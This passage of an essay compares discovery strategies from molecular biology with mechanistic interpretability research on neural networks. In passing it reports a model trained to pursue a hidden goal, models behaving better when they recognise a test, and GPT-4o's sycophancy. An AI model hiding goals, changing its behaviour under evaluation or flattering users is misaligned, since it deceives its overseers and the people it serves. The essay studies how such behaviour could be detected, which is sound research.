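An intervention can also mislead when the graph is right, because a network may have a backup. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary", and identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. Disabling all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little began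 copying it instead.

Anyone who had disabled only those three heads and looked at the output would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Similar masking could occur in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model usually reaches an answer by parallel routes. They also found features that suppress a word that is already likely, including one that suppresses "Austin", though they are unsure what these features are for. If removing the features that promote "Austin" also weakens the one that suppresses it, the measured effect will be too small.

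The opposite error is to conclude that a route carried most of the influence because suppressing it changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied the model trained to pursue a hidden goal, which had learned to put chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly to this answer, less than other routes did. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables", which can happen when two answers are so close that a small influence decides between them.

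Geneticists deal with hidden relationships by combining mutations, and the Cambridge experiments depended on it. Different arrangements of two parts can look alike when an experimenter changes one part at a time and still differ when both change:

| How the two parts are related | Change A | Change B | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B in a chain | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B is a backup for A | Works | Works | Fails |
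| A and B are frameshifts of opposite sign | Fails | Fails | Works |

The first and third rows are identical until the last column. In the second, single changes suggest that neither part matters.

Testing combinations is difficult because their number grows quickly. A graph with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Crick and colleagues had about 80 mutants, which make more than 3,000 pairs, and they tested a few dozen. They could stop there because their theory predicted which combinations would be informative and what each should do.

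An attribution graph can guide the choice in the same way. For example, to test the doubtful shortcut from Dallas to Austin, researchers could hold the Texas features at zero and then suppress the Dallas features as well. If "Austin" becomes even less likely, Dallas influences it by some route other than those Texas features. If the probability of "Austin" doesn't change further, the shortcut is probably an artefact of the transcoder, unless a backup compensates for its loss.

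## What the discoveries have in common and where they differ

Philosophers and historians have studied these five episodes to work out how the researchers succeeded and whether others could do the same. Some describe patterns of reasoning. Others think the laboratory set-up mattered more than reasoning, and they disagree about how much credit theorists deserve.

### Filling in an outline

Darden's strategies begin with an incomplete account of a mechanism. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, sorts the pieces of such an account into three kinds of box. A piece is a black box if researchers know neither the part nor its job, a grey box if they know or suspect the job but not the part, and a glass box if they have good evidence for both. Crick's adaptor was a grey box in 1955. The short-lived RNA that Volkin and Astrachan found a year later does not fit the scheme, because they had the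 part but did not know its job.

One strategy, schema instantiation, is to take a general outline of a type of mechanism and fill in the particulars. Biochemists had such an outline for making molecules whose bonds need energy:

starting materials + energy + enzymes → high-energy intermediate → product

Zamecnik's group put amino acids and ATP into the outline of protein synthesis, and Hoagland found the intermediate. But as Darden points out, it had no place for nucleic acids, which set the order of the amino acids but are neither ingredients nor products.

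An outline can also come from a related problem. After Jacob and Monod had explained the lactose genes of *E. coli*, biologists used the repressor to explain how the bacterium controls its genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid. They had to reverse the outline, because lactose makes its repressor release the DNA, whereas tryptophan helps its repressor bind. The tryptophan genes therefore turn off when the cell has enough tryptophan. This explanation was correct but incomplete, and some results did not fit until biologists added a second control, called attenuation, which the lactose genes do not have.

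Another strategy, modular subassembly, is to build a hypothesis from kinds of parts that biologists already know. It often works because evolution reuses parts, and each newly discovered kind gives biologists more options. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which explained how some viruses get their genes into a host's DNA. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues used the same enzyme in a hypothesis about bacteria that seemed to produce useful mutations on demand. They proposed that the cell makes varied RNAs, selects one that works and copies it into its DNA. Nobody found how cells could select the RNA, and the hypothesis turned out to be false.

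Darden still recommends generalising from a success and narrowing the generalisation when exceptions appear. That works only if people accept the exceptions. Englesberg reported an exception to the repressor model in the mid-1960s, but sceptics did not accept it until about 1971.

### Forward from DNA, backward from protein

Researchers who have no outline of the mechanism can reason one step at a time, asking what the known parts could do next (forward chaining) or what must have come just before (backward chaining).

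In 1953, Watson and Crick chained forward, reasoning from the structure of DNA to what it could do next. Each base pairs with only one partner, so if the two strands separate, new bases can line up along each and make two identical molecules. Zamecnik and Hoagland chained backward, reasoning from the finished protein to the step before it. Strong bonds hold a protein's amino acids together, and forming them takes energy, so the earlier step must supply amino acids that already carry that energy.

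In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver describe the discovery of protein synthesis as two fields filling the gaps in one mechanism. Molecular biologists started from DNA and reasoned that RNA carries its sequence to the place where protein forms. Biochemists worked back from the finished protein to activated amino acids, where they unexpectedly found RNA. The two lines of work met at transfer RNA, which carries the amino acid and pairs with messenger RNA.

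Nobody planned for the two groups' work to meet. Fry, drawing on Rheinberger, explains that molecular biologists cared about codes and information, while biochemists cared about isolating molecules and finding out how they react. As far as Fry could determine, Lipmann was the only member of the RNA Tie Club who cited the Boston results early on. Contact between the groups did not help at once. In 1957 Hoagland went to Cambridge to work with Crick on reading the code from individual transfer RNAs, which Fry thinks was hopeless with the techniques of the time.

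### Taking a system apart

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two other strategies in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Decomposition means dividing what a system does into smaller jobs, and localisation means assigning each job to a part. Zamecnik's group decomposed protein synthesis into activation, attachment and transfer, and localised the first two in the soluble fraction and the last in the microsomes.

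They could also take the cell apart physically with a centrifuge and study the parts before they had a theory of them. Bacteria use more than 200 large molecules to make protein, and biochemists identified most of them by purifying whatever a test-tube system needed to do the same, with only a modest contribution from bacterial genetics.

The ribosomal template was a mistake in localisation. Biologists were right that something has to hold the order of the amino acids, but wrong to think it was ribosomal RNA. Intervening in several ways can help prevent such mistakes. Darden reports that Carl Craver recommends combining three kinds of experiment: starting the mechanism and following a tracer through it, removing or damaging a part, and adding more of a part. The five episodes include an example of each: radioactive leucine, the frameshift mutants and poly-U, respectively.

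Recomposition, a term from Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, means putting a system back together using what one has learned about its parts. Siekevitz did this crudely when he recombined two fractions of liver. A full version came much later, in 2001, when Yoshihiro Shimizu, Takuya Ueda and colleagues in Tokyo made protein from purified ribosomes, transfer RNA and more than 30 separately purified proteins.

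### Ruling out alternatives

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt asked in *Strong Inference*, an article in *Science*, why some fields advance much faster than others. He attributed molecular biology's speed to its method. Researchers wrote down several competing hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one, carried it out cleanly, and repeated the process with the remaining hypotheses. Platt reported that Crick and Brenner usually had logical trees of these hypotheses and experiments on their blackboards. The experiment on heavy ribosomes fits this description well, since Brenner, Jacob and Meselson had three hypotheses and chose measurements that would distinguish them.

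The method can fail if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Darden describes how Crick reviewed the mismatch between the base compositions of DNA and ribosomal RNA in 1959. He located the problem in the step from DNA to RNA and worked systematically through ways of changing that step. All of them kept the ribosome as the template, so none included a separate messenger. An experimenter could have excluded all but one of these options and still been left with a false answer.

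Platt's method also does not explain how Zamecnik came across radioactive leucine in RNA. Nobody in Boston was choosing between hypotheses about transfer RNA, because nobody there suspected it existed.

### Systems that produce surprises

Such surprises are central to Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's *Toward a History of Epistemic Things* (1997), a book about Zamecnik's laboratory in Boston. Rheinberger describes the wider history of protein synthesis as one of "quirks and breaks". He argues that scientists mostly work with an experimental system, the materials, instruments and procedures that a laboratory keeps running and gradually changes. A good system is stable enough to give repeatable results and open enough to produce unplanned ones. Zamecnik's group began with a question about cancer, moved on to energy, and ended up with a new kind of RNA, largely by following what the system did.

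Rheinberger also distinguishes the thing under study, which is necessarily vague at first, from the tools that researchers understand well enough to rely on. Something can change from one to the other. Soluble RNA was a puzzle in 1956, and by 1964 Nirenberg and Leder were using it as a reagent to identify codons.

This convincingly describes what happened in Boston, but it is hard to use as advice because people recognise a productive system mainly by what it has already produced. Delbrück's fungus was also simple and convenient, but it led to little. The systems that did well had a reliable measurement and parts that an experimenter could remove and put back. A laboratory can at least check for those in advance.

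### The strategies compared

The table compares each strategy with the five episodes. Most entries are inferences from the experiments, not judgements by the people who described the strategies.

| | Phages and *E. coli* | Code by theory | Transfer RNA | Messenger RNA | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema instantiation | Helped with tryptophan, misled with arabinose | Misled: amino acids fitting into holes | Helped find activation, but had no place for RNA | Misled: ribosome cast as template | Helped: synthetic RNA cast as messenger |
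| Modular subassembly | Helped: repressors reused | Absent | Helped: activation was a familiar kind of reaction | Helped: known phage RNA joined to known ribosomes | Little used |
| Forward and backward chaining | Little used | Misled: Gamow went straight from DNA to protein | Helped, backward from protein | Helped, forward from the gene | Helped, forward from a known RNA |
| Decomposition and localisation | Helped: phage DNA and protein tracked separately | Absent | Helped | Misled, then helped | Helped: extract emptied of its own messages |
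| Strong inference | Helped: mutation before or after exposure | Helped Brenner exclude overlapping codes | Helped at single steps | Helped in 1960, failed in 1959 | Helped with frameshifts, little used for poly-U |
| Experimental system | Helped, but hid split genes | Absent | Helped, despite turnover reactions | Helped | Helped, but excess magnesium hid start codons |

Every strategy misled someone or left something out, so none of them guarantees success. The attempt to deduce the genetic code differed from the others because the theorists had no experimental system and no way to take anything apart. Even their best result, Brenner's proof, relied on data that biochemists had collected for other reasons.

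### How much credit theory deserves

Crick argued for theory in his 1957 lecture on protein synthesis. He proposed that the sequence of bases determines the sequence of amino acids, and added the central dogma. He admitted that there was almost no direct evidence for either, but said that people who tried to build a useful theory without them usually got lost. Horace Judson's *The Eighth Day of Creation* (1979), a history based on long interviews, gives prominence to Crick, Brenner, Jacob and Monod and to the ideas they argued about.

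Rheinberger and Fry tell the story from the experimenters' point of view. Fry quotes a memoir in which Hoagland pictured the biochemists hacking through a jungle towards a lost temple while Crick flew overhead "on gossamer wings of theory". Hoagland meant this admiringly, but the biochemists, not Crick, found transfer RNA.

Fry accepts that some very general theories succeeded, including base pairing as the basis of heredity, Crick's two principles, and Jacob and Monod's account of gene control. He objects to theories about the detailed workings of systems with many parts, such as how cells break down protein or cut the non-coding pieces out of RNA, though he treats Crick's adaptor as a rare exception.

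Fry also doubts that correct predictions persuade scientists as much as people suppose. He cites the historian Stephen Brush, who found that physicists do not seem to give a theory more credit for predicting new facts than for convincingly explaining known ones. Geneticists likewise accepted Thomas Hunt Morgan's theory that chromosomes carry genes mainly because it explained results they already had.

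The discoveries of transfer RNA and messenger RNA support opposite sides of the argument over whether biologists needed theory. The Boston group found transfer RNA without needing Crick's theory. Volkin and Astrachan's experiment detected messenger RNA, but nobody recognised it for four years, until Brenner and Crick were discussing a theoretical problem that it would solve. Theory was better than experiment at explaining what a known part was for, but worse at turning up parts that nobody had imagined.

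Trained networks are closer to the messenger RNA case, because researchers can read every neuron and weight from the start but mostly cannot explain what these do. That would make theory more useful in interpretability than Fry found it in biochemistry. If the superposition hypothesis is right, however, the real parts are also hidden, and finding them requires experiments.

### The case for using these strategies on AI

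In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that AI researchers should adopt discovery strategies from the life sciences. They criticize the usual approach to explaining AI decisions, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a particular situation. One such method marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision. Another finds a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Both are useful, but neither shows how the system would behave in untested circumstances.

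CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not predicted this error, and marking the label as the important part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and written words. This finding explains the error and allows researchers to predict others like it.

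Kästner and Crook therefore recommend that researchers use decomposition, localisation and systematic intervention, and apply many methods to one system until the results fit together. Their main example is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied at OpenAI.

### How the curve circuit works

The team began by sorting the neurons in the first five layers into families, such as detectors for lines, colour contrasts and curves. To do this, they generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. One layer has ten curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle.

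They then followed the connections back towards the input, layer by layer, which is backward chaining in Darden's sense. The earliest neurons in the circuit respond to small edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these edges into lines and rough curves, and then combine those into the final detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the ten detectors are rotated versions of one design, so a few sentences are enough to describe it.

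In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked for other explanations of what these neurons do. One neuron might have been a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. The team drew artificial curves and varied them systematically. The neuron responded to these plain drawings, in some cases at 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour made little difference. It responded more weakly to angles, but its response grew as the team rounded them off.

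Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Photographs that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve. Weak activations were far more common and harder to interpret. When the team weighted each activation by its strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total by a conservative estimate. Some of the rest were probably labelling errors, because after looking at so many curves Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not tell them from faint curves. A barely visible change in a drawing could also alter the detectors' response sharply.

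### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

In its most demanding test, a recomposition, the team set the weights of curve detectors by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built detectors responded to drawn curves approximately as the originals did, across a range of angles and sizes. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the result as a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program.

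Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. The program's size supports their view. A short program has no room for 50,000 memorised weights, so if it produces working detectors, its success must be due mostly to the ideas behind it.

The test shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves much as the original does, but a different algorithm might match the original's responses too. Similarly, an adaptor of only three bases would have done the job Crick described, but cells use a much larger molecule. The team modelled their weights on the connections they had traced in InceptionV1, so their algorithm is less likely to match the responses by coincidence. A match on drawn curves is also weaker evidence than a successful transplant, in which hand-built neurons replace the originals and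 the network still classifies photographs correctly.

The rebuilding tested an account of ten neurons, but its largest limitation is that it could not show whether those neurons were the right parts to study.

### What researchers have found since

The ten detectors did not cover every angle equally well. *Curve Detectors* reported two large gaps. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to curves at two different angles, helped fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features for some of the missing angles. One double curve neuron split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for both. As Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, which suggests the double feature was at least partly a product of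 the method. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early study, not a systematic survey.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, now think that both the neurons and the autoencoder features give a fragmented view of something continuous (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026). They found that the curve detectors all read from a single "curve manifold", a smooth surface or line in activation space where nearby points represent similar curves.

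A simplified example shows how that could produce the gaps. Suppose the network stores a curve's angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and a neuron tuned to the angle φ has the activation

ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

This neuron is active only when the curve is within about 37 degrees of φ. If neighbouring neurons are tuned to angles 90 degrees apart, a curve halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and activates neither, though its position on the circle is as definite as any other. An autoencoder could add a feature for that angle, and a larger one could add several more. The circle would stay the same, but the number of curve detectors would depend on the autoencoder.

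To find such shapes, Fel and colleagues replaced the single directions of an SAE with small blocks of directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the activations within an active block can take any combination of values. They tested this on artificial data made by adding known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. The best possible result was 99%. The test favoured the new methods because the data matched their assumptions. In a real image model, blocks also described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and most concepts needed two to four dimensions.

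None of this refutes the hand-built circuit, because the original neurons exist and respond much as the team said. But a correct account of ten neurons can leave out a larger pattern they belong to, as Zamecnik's correct account of three steps left out messenger RNA.

The work on curves has not led to an account of the whole network either. In 2020 Olah called fully understanding one network an open challenge, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed understanding InceptionV1 "on a zoomed out scale" as future work.

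The effort required is part of the reason. *Curve Detectors* reports that its researchers expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them, even though they had grasped the basics at first glance. Kästner and Crook accept that this kind of research is expensive and think it may be worthwhile mainly where failures would be serious. They expect some savings because patterns recur within a network, findings may carry over to similar networks, and researchers can automate some of the work. They also admit that networks may not divide neatly into parts and that researchers may lack the concepts to describe them. But they think that only serious attempts will show how far a given network can be divided into parts, and that scientists can invent concepts as needed.

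The team started with curves partly because they are easy to draw in whatever number an experiment requires, and because only a few layers separate the curve detectors from the image. Researchers who study how a language model decides to deceive someone have neither advantage.

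## Whether the comparison with molecular biology holds

Strategies that worked on ribosomes may not work on neural networks. The famous discoveries may not represent everything biologists tried, and networks differ from cells in ways that affect how people study them. Some critics also doubt that a large network contains any mechanism simple enough for a person to understand.

### Remembering the successes

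People study these episodes mainly because most of them ended in a discovery. To find out whether a habit helps, we also need to count the failures, which left far fewer records. If eight out of ten famous discoveries began with a simple organism, but so did eight out of ten forgotten projects, that would be no reason to choose a simple organism.

The failures we know about often came from the same habits as the successes. Crick's liking for elegant ideas led him to both the adaptor hypothesis and the comma-free code. Delbrück chose the light-sensitive fungus for the same reason he had chosen phages. Biologists who applied the repressor model to other genes were right about tryptophan and wrong about arabinose.

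Such pairs are useful because they show the same habit leading to different outcomes. Crick proposed the adaptor because nucleic acids have no oily hollows to fit oily amino acids. Much of the comma-free code's appeal came from producing the number 20, which other schemes could also produce. This suggests trusting an elegant idea more when it solves a physical difficulty than when it reproduces a number, though one pair of cases is weak evidence.

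To get a fairer sample, a historian could list the problems that biologists thought important in 1950, including Zamecnik's question about how tumours make protein, and follow each one whether or not it was solved. The sample should also include later fields where similar methods worked less well.

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) describes one such field, the study of apoptosis, in which cells kill themselves. When Lazebnik joined it, researchers were discovering new components almost weekly. An older colleague warned that such fields tend to produce crystal-clear models, but then the models' predictions fail and the hoped-for drugs don't work. Apoptosis research later reached that stage. By 2002, researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year. They had also published more than 23,000 on one protein, p53, which helps prevent tumours, but Lazebnik thought its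 function was only becoming more mysterious.

Molecular biologists may have succeeded between 1940 and 1966 partly because they were working on something with an unusually simple explanation, so the sample may favour easy problems as well as good researchers. All cells make protein in much the same few steps, whereas whether a cell kills itself, a process called apoptosis, depends on a balance among many proteins. Explaining how a language model copies a name could be like explaining protein synthesis, while explaining how it deceives a user could be like explaining apoptosis.

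### How networks differ from cells

An interpretability researcher with access to a model can read every weight, change any of them and repeat a run exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare such a researcher to a biologist who knows the structure of every relevant molecule and every reaction in every cell of the body. They call it a paradox that people can know a network so completely at this level and still not understand it.

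This access strengthens the lessons about intervention and controls. The Cambridge group could combine only the mutations it had found, whereas an interpretability researcher can combine any changes to a network and test them against thousands of random ones. The lessons about isolating the parts are weaker, because a researcher can measure any neuron without damaging the network. Zamecnik's group spent years learning to break cells open without ruining them, and biologists took so long to recognise messenger RNA partly because it was scarce.

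Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This overstates how much people designed. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training method, but Kästner and Crook stress that the structure needing explanation emerges during training.

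The products people use are also less closed than a single network. An AI agent may combine a model with search tools, a rule for choosing among likely words, and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the model alone may not explain what the combination does. This strengthens the case for checking results in the whole system, as geneticists did when they used living bacteria to identify the stop codons.

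Developers replace their leading models within months, which weakens the case for a phage treaty on frontier models. The original treaty was useful because biologists could still study T4 decades later. If an interpretability group spent six years checking its assay, as Zamecnik's group did, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the end. Researchers could instead agree to concentrate on open models such as GPT-2 Small, which remain available.

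The rapid replacement of models also makes it more important to look for findings that will outlast a particular model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size, even when different components carry it out. A group that records only which neurons matter will have to start again with the next model.

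Separately trained networks also have no common ancestor, which weakens the argument from *E. coli* to the elephant.

None of the five episodes involved anything like a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Excess magnesium distorted experiments on protein synthesis, but Khorana's group could reveal the distortion by using less. A model recognises a test from its content, so a more revealing test may also be easier to recognise. Researchers can therefore rely less on repeatability than the phage group could, because a test can give the same reassuring result every time and still be wrong about ordinary use. It matters more that they check the assay itself. Exact replay helps because they can run the same test again with the model's signals for "this is a test" suppressed and see whether its behaviour changes.

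### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question whether AI reasoning consists of specific processes that people could grasp. They point out that a trained network, like the weather or a brain, has a vast number of parts with weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracing every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

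Their most precise argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A shorter description also tends to leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

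This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but protein synthesis suggests a way round it. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, roughly a megabyte of information, and no paragraph can replace it. Biologists can still explain on one page how the cell turns a gene into protein, because the same machinery works on thousands of genes. A network might likewise apply a few general mechanisms to a large amount of learned detail. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, work roughly this way. But nobody has shown that most of what a large model does works like this, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that the dangerous behaviour will be in the learned detail.

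Explanations sometimes capture rare cases. Gao and colleagues used a mechanism to predict the bracket errors of small language models. The task was trivial, but these errors were the kind of edge case that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five methods that raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisations, the generated images that activate a neuron strongly, are often too strange to interpret.
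- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences.
- In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
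- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get fewer resources.

A list of disappointments has the opposite bias to a list of famous discoveries. Saliency maps, one item on the list, are also a poor example because they belong to the piecemeal approach that Kästner and Crook want researchers to move beyond. Potts lists successes. In 2013, for instance, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of tracing an image network's decisions to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for another type of language model.

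Potts concedes, however, that interpretability has no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI corrected the problem by changing the model's training and standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. Potts writes that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

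Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. They report that this approach has made models more honest and harder to attack.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the claim that looking for mechanisms is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. A pattern spread over many neurons can also be part of a mechanism. If Williams and colleagues are right, the complaint about complexity is an objection to overly fine-grained descriptions, and representation engineers may be studying mechanisms at a higher level.

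The remaining claim is a practical one, that safety work can proceed without understanding mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) partly supports this. It notes that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by experiment and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, and that behaviour which unfolds over many words is especially hard to analyse.

### A broken radio and a games console

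Lazebnik suspected that apoptosis researchers were stuck because of a general flaw in how biologists work. To look for the flaw, Lazebnik imagined biologists using their usual methods on a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

The biologists buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and then the metal aerial at the end of it, which becomes the Most Important Component. A student finds a different part that some radios need instead, and a long quarrel follows until someone discovers the switch that determines which of the two is necessary. Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.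 They can replace a component that has visibly burnt out, but if several components are out of tune, they will probably never repair the radio, because bad tuning doesn't change how the parts look or connect.

Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could fix a broken radio and biologists would struggle to, because engineers have a better language for describing systems. An engineer's circuit diagram gives a value for each component and follows fixed rules, so any engineer can read it and spot familiar modules such as amplifiers. A biologist's diagram puts a favourite protein in the middle with arrows to everything else. Lazebnik therefore wanted biologists to learn a formal, quantitative language.

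Interpretability researchers already have exact values for every connection, but that hasn't been enough to explain how the networks work. They lack the engineer's stock of familiar modules. The radio story also understates how much researchers can learn by removing parts. Crick and colleagues worked out the triplet code from mutations they knew only as "plus" and "minus", because they had a theory that predicted what the combinations would do.

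Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers with hammer damage and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment of this kind, applying popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of them. The "behaviours" they studied were the start-up sequences of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

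To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops none | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and one game can depend on that circuit during start-up when the other games do not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might therefore wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

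Other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched most often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to that brightness. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like a brain's, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used a statistical method to infer which regions influence which others, and it got some connections right and others wrong. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, they recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but learned little about how the chip processes information.

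None of this revealed what computer science students learn about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The chip has a compact mechanism, and a set of respected methods failed to find it. Disappointing results from several methods are therefore weak evidence that networks have no such mechanism. But engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy of modules, while nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a compact mechanism there either.

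Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly what the chip was computing, for instance by making it repeat one mathematical operation. They also suggest that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors have adders can look for one.

Biologists had both advantages in 1961, although Jonas and Kording do not discuss them. Poly-U was in effect a program that repeated one instruction, and the Cambridge group had its theory of reading frames. Interpretability researchers can choose equally simple inputs, so the lesson about isolating one function carries over well, at least for behaviours that simple inputs can produce.

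### What an explanation has to supply

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have also tried to define a successful explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it must explain the model itself rather than the larger product, refer to things that really exist in the model, give a chain of causes without gaps, and be open to refutation.

The second condition is harder to apply to a network than to a cell. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components in the physical hardware, but admits that this needs more discussion.

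Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match both the model's intermediate steps and its outputs. One program might compute 6 × 7 by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. Both give 42, but repeated addition would be a false explanation of how the second program gets it.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. When researchers change the size of a sparse autoencoder, they often find that one feature splits into several, and many take this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that a coarse division and a fine one can both be good, and that the better choice depends on the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

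The history of protein synthesis partly supports them. Biochemists divided the process by following the energy and molecular biologists by following the sequence, and both divisions were right. But the idea that the ribosome's own RNA was the template was wrong for any purpose. Even if there are several good ways to divide up a network, researchers need experiments that rule out the bad ones.

Hu and colleagues point out that a network may not use the information a researcher can read from it. They also note that if removing a part changes the behaviour, this shows that the part matters but not what it does. A zebra finch's song breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence one region of its brain, but it recovers if they destroy that region permanently. The immediate failure came partly from disruption to other regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

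Researchers can learn more by comparing interventions, as in an experiment on mice preparing to move. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both sides, normal activity did not return before the movement was due. Together, these results showed that either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

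Hu and colleagues draw their lessons from neuroscience, which is in some ways a closer precedent than molecular biology. Neuroscientists first attributed face recognition to single cells and later turned to patterns across many cells, and research on image networks has followed a similar path. Neuroscience is also less encouraging. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that scientists do not generally know how the output of a brain area depends on its input. Leaving neuroscience out of a sample of past sciences would make the prospects for interpretability look too good.

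Others doubt that researchers should expect to find neat circuits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which concerns language models and linguistics, argues that a pattern can be real and explanatory even if it doesn't correspond to any single mechanism. Researchers will not find a circuit in a brain or a large network that implements a rule of language exactly. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) goes further and argues that the things people want explained take shape as people interact with a system, so nobody will find them ready-made inside it. That may be true of explanations for everyday users. But Williams and colleagues treat explanations for researchers as a separate goal, and researchers need to know what a model will do in situations no user has yet created.

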